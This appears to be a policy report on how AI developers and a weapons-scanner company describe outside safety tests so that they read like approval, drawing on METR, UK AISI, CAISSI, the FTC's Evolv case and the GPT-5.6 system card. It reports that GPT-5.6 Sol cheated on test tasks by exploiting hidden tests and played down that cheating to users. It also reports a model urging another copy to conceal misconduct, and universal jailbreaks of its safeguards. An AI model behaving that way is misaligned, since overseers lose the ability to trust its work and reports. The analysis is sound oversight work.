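# Preventing AI developers from presenting safety evaluations and audits as endorsements

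## What does an outside safety test of an AI model establish?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Before a new model goes on sale, its developer usually tests it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers also let outside bodies, including government institutes, nonprofits and private firms, run their own tests. The developer then cites the outside test in its launch post, sales material and system card, the document describing a model's tests and safeguards at release.

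The statement "an independent institute tested our model before release" can be true and still lead a customer or an investor to believe that the institute found the model safe or permitted its release. Whether that belief is right depends on what the institute did, which people describe loosely using five words with quite different meanings.

In an outside evaluation, someone independent of the company gives a named version of a model a set of tasks and reports how it performed on the risks those tasks cover. An audit checks the company's own claims or practices against stated criteria, using information that the public does not have. For example, an auditor might check the claim that an intruder could not steal the model's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal, includes in its definition both checking claims and assessing the company's systems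 and practices against relevant standards. It also requires "deep, secure access to non-public information". Sending prompts to a model and scoring the replies is therefore an evaluation rather than an audit, however carefully it is done.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or an organisation meets a published standard. A company can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate covers the company's procedures, not how any particular model behaves. Approval is a legal decision by an authority that a product may be sold. Drug regulators, for example, approve drugs, and selling a drug without that approval is illegal.

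An endorsement is a statement, or just an impression in the reader's mind, that another body recommends or vouches for the product. Unlike an evaluation or an audit, which requires a tester to do something, an implied endorsement can arise from the developer's wording alone.

### The testers and their powers

The US government's testing centre for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of the documents from 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of abilities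 that may threaten national security, such as hacking or work on chemical weapons. Its listed duties include no power to approve or refuse a model. They do include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the centre both tests the industry's products and defends the industry's interests abroad.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is a government research body. METR is a US nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and reviews developers' reports on risk. Private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, work for developers under contract. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access to non-public information on custom terms that outsiders rarely see, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment.

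None of these testers has legal power to approve a model. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute is not a regulator, that its evaluations do not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that it is not responsible for release decisions. It also concedes that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or assure anyone that its safeguards work. Buckley's *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (2024), a summary for the trade association techUK, reports that the institute describes itself as a "supplementary layer of oversight" whose findings serve as early warnings. If the testers raise no warning, a reader learns only that they found nothing they thought worth raising in the areas they examined.

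The areas a test covers can be narrow. In July 2026 UK AISI published results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its staff gave the models short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty. They also run cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. The results are informative about hacking but don't cover biology or deception.

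In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Section 3 directs officials to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, and states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing one. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves drugs. The signed text forbids this approach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

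That clause limits only what officials can build under this order, and the government still has other ways to stop a product. Within days of the order, federal officials barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) called chaotic and a possible preview of how regulation would go. So a US official can block a model, or part of its market, even though no one has the job of approving models.

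### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's work on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a good case to study because METR's post describes both what it did and the conditions it worked under. OpenAI gave METR generous access by the standards of outside evaluations. It provided the final checkpoint, which is the saved version of the model closest to the product on sale, and a "railfree" version that, judging by its name, had its guardrails off. It also provided the raw chain of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers), a setup guide for running the model in OpenAI's coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's main safety claims.

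The headline measurement was the model's time horizon. METR keeps a suite of software tasks and estimates for each how long a skilled person would need. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success $p$ on a task of length $t$, roughly

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The number $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means even odds on a job that would take a person two hours.

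GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task rules out, to get a better result. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that exposed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result varied enormously depending on how METR counted these runs.

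| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The largest estimate is more than twenty times the smallest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. The estimates differ because $h$ depends heavily on the longest tasks, where a strong model starts to fail. If the cheating runs on those tasks count as failures, the curve drops below one half at a shorter task length. If they count as successes, the curve may not drop that far anywhere in the suite, and $h$ has to be extrapolated. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval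 is nearly nine hundred times its lower end. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even the rate of cheating depends partly on the test.

METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous abilities. The time-horizon test could not support this judgement, so METR based it on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own numbers, and a reader who knows only that "METR evaluated the model" would not guess this.

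The evaluation also focused mainly on what the model can do, and much less on how it tends to behave. For evidence about behaviour, METR relied on what it happened to observe and on incidents OpenAI had told it about, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR found these incidents somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches overt misbehaviour, it would probably also catch worse tendencies such as systematic power-seeking. But METR also warned that a future model that misbehaves less visibly might have learned to hide it. Ordinary pre-release tests can't determine whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

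The terms of an outside test also affect what it establishes. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone because of it. METR was also free to publish anything based only on information that had become public. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR, which had already denied in 2024 that it had audited models, therefore warned that the work "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight or accountability". It did not consider the arrangement improper, and called the evaluation "an excellent step forward".

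If a developer has the right to stop METR from publishing an unfavourable conclusion, a favourable one is weaker evidence than it would be from a tester free to publish either way. This is true even if METR acts in good faith and the developer never uses the right, because outsiders would not see any conclusions that were blocked.

### How much confidence an audit can support

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can see such differences at a glance. The levels grade how much a reader may rely on an audit's conclusions, not how safe the model is, and a dangerous model could receive a very thorough audit.

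At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. The paper calls this the peak of current practice and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2 the auditor needs more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The auditor also examines the company as a whole, since a model can do harm inside the company before anyone sells it. The paper sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art. At AAL-3 auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they could rule out material deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons, and the paper lists the research that might change this.

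METR's post gives no AAL for its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but the work appears to fall at the bottom of the scale. It covered one model and relied on OpenAI for benchmark scores and incident reports, and METR said it could not test whether the model was evading OpenAI's monitoring. It was still among the more open evaluations of the year.

Some of the paper's authors work at organizations that would benefit from a market in audits, including METR and the testing company UL Solutions, which is a reason for some care with its recommendations. It is less of a reason to doubt the scale, because the scale puts the best assurance now available at its lowest level, and people who sell assurance have little to gain from saying so.

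The paper also points out that a developer can change a model, the software around it or its safeguards at any time, so an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that every audit state the assumptions on which it holds and lapse automatically when one of them fails. A launch post has no such mechanism, so its claim about a past test stays on the website even after the finding has become misleading.

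They also recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Both were still proposals in January 2026. Certification requires an authorised body with a published standard, which the authors think the field has yet to build for the safety of frontier models.

### The American tests that nobody outside can see

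The US government has had voluntary testing agreements with five developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024 and gave the centre access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of unreleased models, and noted that developers often hand over models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions is a sensible way to find out the worst a model can do, but the result may describe a version no customer will ever use, and it gives no evidence that the safeguards on the commercial version work.

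Later in May the announcement disappeared from the government's website. The link first led to an error page and then to the centre's home page, as Reuters reported in ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained why.

The White House's June order then gave the security agencies a more central role. Under the order, officials develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers, who may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

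The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for voluntary AI safety tests was complete. Rozen's Reuters report, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026), described the framework as a set of tests of hacking ability. The official did not immediately say how the government would report results or what metrics it would use. A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would learn the details. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

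The advocacy group Protect Democracy had by then sued for the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages. The group shared them with Marcus (2026), who then wrote *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* and qualified that headline with the words "Very partly". The disclosure seems to have stopped there. By early November the administration had declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

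The centre also stopped publishing its own reports over the same months. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on that report, names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and a colleague on 26 June asking them to let publication continue as far as possible. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help researchers and testers across the field. In August Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the reported blocking of assessment reports and the removal of documents about the testing agreements. Khanna (2026) also noted that one director had lasted four days and the next about three months.

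The claim that the centre stopped publishing needs some qualification. After the June order it still released two assessments of Chinese models, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and then NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But both date from July, and on 24 November the centre's home page still showed the GLM-5.2 assessment as its news. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, states flatly that the centre has stopped publishing its research. The centre had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

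The two July assessments also covered the models that the public least needs the government's help to test. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model and Kimi K3 was about to become one, so any competent laboratory could repeat the tests. Outsiders cannot repeat tests of an unreleased or stripped-down version of an American company's closed model.

Suppose a developer writes that CAISSI tested its new model before release and raised no objection. To check this, a reader would have to know which version the centre received, whether its safeguards were on, which risks the test covered and what score would have caused concern. For a test of hacking under the June order, the method is classified, the participating companies hold the framework, and the results stay with the government and the developer. Officials who received the model under nondisclosure terms may not feel free to correct the developer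 in public. And "no objection" means very little when the tester's published duties do not include objecting. With METR's evaluation, a reader can see the access, the method and the terms, and can dispute the conclusion. Here the developer's sentence is the whole public record, so outsiders cannot tell whether it leaves anything out.

There is a case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass, which is why UK AISI also keeps the details of its methods confidential. Publishing questions about cyberattacks could help attackers. These reasons hardly apply to the name and version of the model, the risks covered or the date of the test, and the two governments openly stated the limited scope of their Kimi K3 assessment.

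The secrecy has also affected the critics' language. Protect Democracy says that Americans deserve to know how the government decides which models are "approved for release", although the order creates no approval. The group believes the executive branch is in practice choosing which companies can release their products, whatever the order says about permits. Outsiders cannot disprove this without the framework's text.

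## In what ways can a test be made to look like approval?

When a test is classified, outsiders have only the developer's sentence about it. But the wording matters for public tests too, since a customer may read the launch post and never open the tester's own report. There are at least eight ways to describe a test so that it looks like approval:

- Claiming a test that did not happen: the company names a body as a tester although that body never tested the product.
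- Turning "tested" into "approved": the company uses a word like "audited", "validated" or "cleared" for work that involved no such judgement.
- Widening the scope: the company presents a result about one risk or task as a verdict on the whole product, often with the word "safe".
- Citing a different version: the tester examined one version of the product, and the company applies the result to another.
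- Quoting only the good findings: the company reports the results that favour the product and leaves out the rest.
- Hiding a tie: the company does not mention that it paid the tester, helped design the test or edited the report.
- Treating silence as clearance: the company presents an authority's failure to object as a favourable finding.
- Borrowing a method's name: someone else runs a test using an official body's published method, and the company attaches the official name to the result.

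The marketing of one AI product, a weapons scanner, contains documented examples of nearly all of them.

### A university centre's report on a weapons scanner

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner whose AI software is supposed to detect weapons and ignore phones and keys. Schools make up about half of its business. By late 2024, more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

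In 2021, Evolv took part in an "operational exercise" with the University of Southern Mississippi's National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4). Three security professionals watched Evolv's weapons scanner at work in a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, and rated it from 0 to 3 in forty-one areas. NCS4 published its report in March 2022 and gave the scanner an overall score of 2.84. Evolv's Richard Abraham then wrote on the company's website that the results gave "third party validation" of the scanner, including its "high-performance weapons detection" and "low false alarm rates". He also called NCS4 "a trusted, fully independent third party".

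The public report had 25 pages. A private version had 52, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Someone mistakenly released the private version in response to a public-records request from IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment. IPVM shared it with the BBC, along with emails and earlier drafts.

In the private version of the report, Evolv's scanner scored 1.3 out of 3 for detecting large knives. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported in November 2022 that it missed them in 42% of 24 walk-throughs, or ten. IPVM puts the detection rate for knives at 53%, slightly below the 58% implied by the BBC's figure, and at zero for some knives. The evaluators had recommended "full transparency to potential customers". In one draft, an Evolv employee used tracked changes to delete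 the 1.3 score and the conclusion that the scanner did not consistently detect knives. Neither appeared in the public report, which merged eight tests of weapons detection into one average of 2.7.

The overall score hid the problem even better. IPVM found that detecting knives counted for as much as showing a red icon when a tablet lost its connection. If the overall score was a plain average of the forty-one areas, a scanner that scored zero on knives and full marks on everything else would have got

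$$\frac{40\times 3+0}{41}\approx 2.93$$

which is higher than the score Evolv actually received. So a customer who saw 2.84 out of 3 could not have told whether the scanner detected knives at all.

Evolv said that publishing the details would give attackers "a blueprint" for getting past its scanners, and that serious customers could read the full report under a non-disclosure agreement. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some results private, but a poor one for publishing the flattering average as validation of "high-performance weapons detection". Evolv could have told the public that the report was incomplete and that the score should not be used to judge the scanner.

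Abraham's post also presented the results as validation of low false alarm rates, even though the evaluators had not tested laptops, umbrellas or tumblers, large harmless objects that often set the scanner off. NCS4's original draft had warned that such objects "will produce false alerts", but Abraham changed "will" to "may". A school district in Rockford, Illinois, that spent more than $2.5 million on the scanners told NBC Chicago that laptops repeatedly set off false alarms.

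The claim of full independence is the easiest to check against the emails. According to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, a draft contract named Evolv as the "sponsor" of the exercise, and two people familiar with the costs estimated the fee at about $20,000. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. It drafted the criteria for scoring its scanner, and its executives marked up the report through at least 14 drafts. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked NCS4 to delete a low score for the scanner's audible alarm, but NCS4 kept it.

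Evolv defended the process by pointing out that every company pays to take part, and denied having changed any results. NCS4 maintained that the tracked changes were only a way of collecting feedback and that the evaluators themselves approved any change to their comments. But although Evolv had described NCS4's work as validation, NCS4 said that its exercises lack the controls needed for validation, that its reports are not "a validation of capabilities", and that it endorses no products.

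It is normal for a company to pay for a test and to check the draft for errors or confidential material. METR told its readers that OpenAI's lawyers had reviewed its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, but Evolv's customers read "fully independent" and had no way of knowing about the fee, the criteria or the drafts.

### The British test

Evolv had also told the BBC in 2022 that Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure had tested its scanner. The Home Office, to which the centre was attached, would neither confirm nor deny this. The centre later became the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of MI5 and advises on physical security.

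On 20 February 2024 Evolv put out a press release headed "Evolv Technologies Corrects Misinformation about the Company". In it, Evolv listed the NPSA among its outside testers and stated that all of their tests had found the scanner "highly effective at detecting firearms and many other types of weapons". The BBC reported three weeks later that the NPSA does not do this kind of testing. By then Evolv had changed the release "to better reflect the process taken", after what it called a discussion with the NPSA.

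In the changed release, which is still on its website, Evolv (2024) writes that the company Metrix NDT, "commissioned by Evolv, tested and validated" the scanner against the NPSA's standards for metal detection. The new wording is better because it names the tester and discloses that Evolv commissioned the work, but "validated" still overstates what Metrix did. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Metrix confirmed that it had tested the scanner against NPSA specifications, but told the BBC that it was "not correct to say we 'validated' the system". Judging the results was outside its remit.

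The sentence just before that one still states that all the outside tests "concluded" that the scanner was highly effective, although Metrix draws no such conclusion. The release also keeps its original date and does not mention the correction, so readers today cannot tell from it that Evolv once named the NPSA as a tester.

Evolv's current web page *Third-Party Testing* also cites the US Department of Homeland Security, describing a designation from the department as "validating its reliability at detecting concealed weapons". The department does look at evidence that a product works before granting the designation, so the claim is not baseless. But the designation's purpose, under the SAFETY Act of 2002, is to limit the seller's legal liability if terrorists strike where its product is in use.

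### What the FTC settlement covered

The FTC sued Evolv in November 2024 and settled the case at the same time. Its press release focuses on the scanner's performance, alleging that Evolv had falsely claimed the scanner could detect all weapons, beat metal detectors on speed and accuracy, and cut labour costs by 70%. That focus does not mean the settlement left out claims about testing.

*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) explains that the FTC's complaint against Evolv had two counts. One concerned the performance claims, and the other concerned the NCS4 report, which Evolv had advertised as "third party validation" by a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had failed to disclose that it helped NCS4 design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored luncheons at NCS4's conferences.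 Ferguson's summary does not mention the fee for the exercise or the British claim, which is also missing from the press release.

The court order that settled the case, signed on 5 December 2024, applies to future claims of both kinds. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the agreed terms, which forbid Evolv to make any misleading representation, "expressly or by implication", about "testing, or the results of any testing". Evolv must also have reliable evidence for the claims it does make. If Evolv again claimed that the NPSA had done a test, it would probably breach the order.

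Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether its statements about NCS4 broke the law. Evolv paid nothing, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't use this type of lawsuit to recover money for past deception. Instead, Evolv had to let certain schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Ferguson supported this remedy but thought it "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority, and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from it.

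Evolv then described the settlement as if the FTC's silence were approval. Evolv (2024) announced that it was "pleased that the FTC did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The FTC had alleged that the scanner failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings. The FTC did not ask the court to rule that the scanner was useless or to take it off the market, but this is weak evidence of the scanner's quality, because the FTC polices what companies claim and the settlement was about Evolv's claims.

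Evolv had been more careful nine months earlier, when a similar inference would have hurt it. The day it issued its press release about the British test, it also disclosed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, had opened an investigation. It quoted the SEC's standard warning that an investigation should not be read as a sign that anyone has broken the law, "nor as a reflection upon any person, entity, or security". A regulator's silence about a product likewise doesn't show that the product works.

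Investors also sued Evolv. Raby's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2024) alleged that the company's statements about NCS4 were misleading, as were both the original and changed versions of its British claim. Evolv agreed to pay $15 million, and a court preliminarily approved the settlement in April 2026 and scheduled a final hearing for September, according to Kessler Topaz's *Evolv Technologies Holdings, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*, a page by a law firm that represents investors. The payment can't be attributed to the testing claims alone, because the suit also accused Evolv of improperly recording millions of dollars in revenue, according to Law360's *In re Evolv Technologies Holdings Inc. Securities Litigation*.

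### How another company described the same British body

Thruvision, a British company that also sells walk-through scanners, published *UK Government National Protective Security Authority ("NPSA") testing update* in October 2025. It wrote that its scanner had been tested "following" the NPSA's test method, and gave the scanner's catalogue number. It also explained that the test is not pass/fail and that the NPSA "does not endorse or approve specific products tested against it".

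Thruvision said the NPSA was confident that the company had followed the method and that the results accurately reflected the scanner's performance. That is a judgement about the quality of the test, whereas Evolv's original release had credited the NPSA with a judgement about the quality of the scanner. A buyer who reads Thruvision's text learns that the results are trustworthy and that the NPSA has no opinion on whether they are good enough.

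The announcement does omit who ran the test and the detection rates, which Thruvision shares only with security professionals and buyers. Its headline also puts "UK Government" before "testing update", so someone who reads only the headline could form the same false belief that Evolv's first version created. Cigarette makers exploited the same confusion when they advertised tar figures from an official test method. An official method's name identifies how a product was measured, but readers can easily take it as a sign that the government approved of the result.

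### The same problems with AI models

In 2024, METR had to correct a misunderstanding about its work, writing, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR did all of it under non-disclosure agreements, had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect whether the companies released their models.

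Readers can take a test for something stronger than it was, even when the developer describes it accurately. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 said that the Alignment Research Center, of which METR was then a part, had tested early versions of the model, could not fine-tune them (adjust them with further training) and never had the final one. The final version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which mattered for the risks in question. OpenAI concluded that the centre would need to test the final version before anyone could make "a reliable judgment". People still came to think of METR as an auditor, though METR did not accuse the developers of calling its work an audit. This is a problem for any remedy that only regulates what developers write.

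Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 led to the best-known dispute about which version of a model someone tested. On the website LMArena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score that put its new model Maverick near the top of the site's ranking. The score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, not the version the public could download. Meta used the word "experimental" in its launch material, but many readers assumed the score applied to the downloadable model. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The site also changed its policies and added the public version, which ranked far lower. The votes measure what users like, not safety, but a safety test of the wrong version would mislead in the same way.

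Settings can matter as much as versions. NCS4 tested Evolv's scanner at one of its highest sensitivity settings, according to IPVM. The FTC alleged that the scanner was unreliable at average settings, and that at higher settings it raised an alarm in as many as 50% of harmless cases. So the good detection scores and low false alarm rates that Evolv advertised came from different settings, and no customer could have both. A developer could similarly combine results from an AI model by citing how capable it is with its safeguards off and how harmless it is with them on.

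The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2024 with money from OpenAI. In December of that year, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of that announcement, and the hidden tie led to a dispute. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and that some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about its involvement. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the group should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

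Epoch then began preparing a group of problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the December result came from a different version of the model that used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed too. But because the funding had been hidden, outsiders had to take this innocent explanation partly on trust. If Epoch and OpenAI had disclosed the funding and the access at the start, readers could have considered both when judging the 25% figure.

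### One launch sentence, changed step by step

All eight changes can happen to a single sentence. Suppose a private testing firm called Larkfield has examined a developer's model called Corvid 2, both invented for this example. An accurate launch post might read: "We paid Larkfield to test an early version of Corvid 2 on ten simulated cyberattacks, using a method published by the government. The model completed two, the testers got past its safeguards within a day, and Larkfield does not approve models."

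| Accurate words | Changed words | What a reader may now believe |
|---|---|---|
| "We paid Larkfield to test" | "The government tested" | A public authority examined the model |
| "test" | "validate" | Larkfield judged the model good enough |
| "on ten simulated cyberattacks" | "for safety" | The test covered every serious risk |
| "an early version of Corvid 2" | "Corvid 2" | The result applies to the model on sale |
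| "the testers got past its safeguards within a day" | (left out) | The safeguards held |
| "We paid Larkfield" | "The independent lab Larkfield" | Larkfield had no tie to the developer |
| "Larkfield does not approve models" | "Larkfield raised no objection to the release" | Larkfield could have stopped the release and chose not to |
| "using a method published by the government" | "in a government-standard test" | The government set a standard and the model met it |

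A copywriter who made every change except the first would write something like "Independently validated for safety in a government-standard test, with no objections to release." This is much shorter than the accurate version and sounds much better, but it contains none of the facts a buyer would need.

Only the claim that the government ran the test is plainly false. "Validate", "for safety" and "independent" are stretches, but the developer could argue over what the words mean. The others are harder to fault on their wording. Larkfield raised no objection, since objecting was never its job. The method was the government's, and an early version of Corvid 2 is still, loosely speaking, Corvid 2. Leaving out that the safeguards were broken adds no false words, but it is probably the change that would matter most to someone deciding whether to use the model.

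## How do frontier developers describe outside testing today?

When developers launch a model, they usually publish a short post for customers and a much longer system card for specialists, and the outside tester may publish its own report. All of these are public for GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI put on general sale on 9 July 2026, so a reader can compare what a tester found with what OpenAI told specialists and what it told customers. This comparison covers only one developer, and others may be more or less careful.

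### What customers read

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-5.6* (2026), credits "external experts" and "expert organizations" with testing the models and their safeguards but names none of them. It does name outsiders who praise the model's usefulness. The president of the coding company Cursor calls GPT-5.6 "an exciting step forward for developers", and a co-founder of Lovable, whose customers build apps with AI, reports that it needs roughly 25% fewer steps than the previous model.

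Because the post leaves out the safety testers' names, OpenAI doesn't borrow the reputation of UK AISI or METR, and no customer can mistake a test by a British government institute for the British government's approval. But a customer who reads only the post also can't look up what the testers found.

In its post, OpenAI tells customers how much testing it did, but not how well its safeguards held up. It calls its safety evaluations the most intensive it has run and mentions about 700,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of automated attacks on the safeguards. UK AISI got past the safeguards in every round of its testing, which OpenAI reports in the system card but not in the post.

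In the post, OpenAI warns customers that people will find new jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, and that perfect security doesn't exist. It also links to the system card. But a customer would probably also want to know that a government institute had just gotten past the safeguards.

The launch post's account of biology is similar. OpenAI writes that its testing suggests GPT-5.6 can support legitimate research but can't by itself create a highly dangerous new threat from start to finish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, concluded that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but this conclusion isn't in the post. Both statements can be true, because helping an expert with part of the work is much less than doing all of it.

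### What specialists read

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names five outside testers and describes their work in separate sections. OpenAI writes that the testers "evaluated", "found" or "judged" something, but never that they approved or validated the model.

| Tester and subject | Version or access, as OpenAI describes it | Main finding that OpenAI reports | Caveat that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
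| SecureBio, biology | Two pre-release checkpoints and a railfree version, with biological filters off | Could substantially help some actors | The model has important weaknesses in judgement and communication |
| Irregular, a security company, hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's own testing software | As good as GPT-5.5 or slightly better; found unknown flaws in widely used systems | The model is still limited against well-defended targets |
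| UK AISI, hacking | Early access to GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, against 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 | The test networks are simpler and smaller than real ones |
| UK AISI, sabotage of safety research | Full chain of thought | No confirmed sabotage unprompted; when placed in the middle of sabotage, the model carried on about 1% of the time | The model sometimes noticed the test, and the test covered few scenarios |
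| UK AISI, safeguards | Exact policy wording, the monitoring system's reasoning and live feedback | Universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round | More testing will probably turn up similar ones |
| Apollo Research, deception and sabotage | GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with earlier models | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming | The model may only be showing its awareness of tests less |
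| METR, software tasks and AI research | No version given | An unusually high rate of cheating; would not enable fully automated AI research | METR did not consider its main measurement robust |

Most of these accounts include something unflattering, and some disclose more than legal caution would favor. For example, OpenAI reports that UK AISI observed GPT-5.6 Sol often playing down its cheating in messages to users while describing it as cheating in its private reasoning. OpenAI also reports that the model set off a security alert at the institute during an impossible task.

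The most damaging part of the account concerns the safeguards. UK AISI's testers often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests, so an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each one. These jailbreaks also seemed to leave the model's hacking skills intact. OpenAI then worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but it doesn't report that the institute checked the fixes.

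There was a similar gap with the previous model. In April, OpenAI wrote that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked all verified serious hacking jailbreaks. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, pointed out that UK AISI had not been able to run proper tests of that final version. It concluded that nobody knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release and that the public had only OpenAI's word. The complaint about relying on OpenAI's word is fair, but a successful UK AISI test would have shown only that the final safeguards stopped the attacks its staff tried, not that the model was safe to release.

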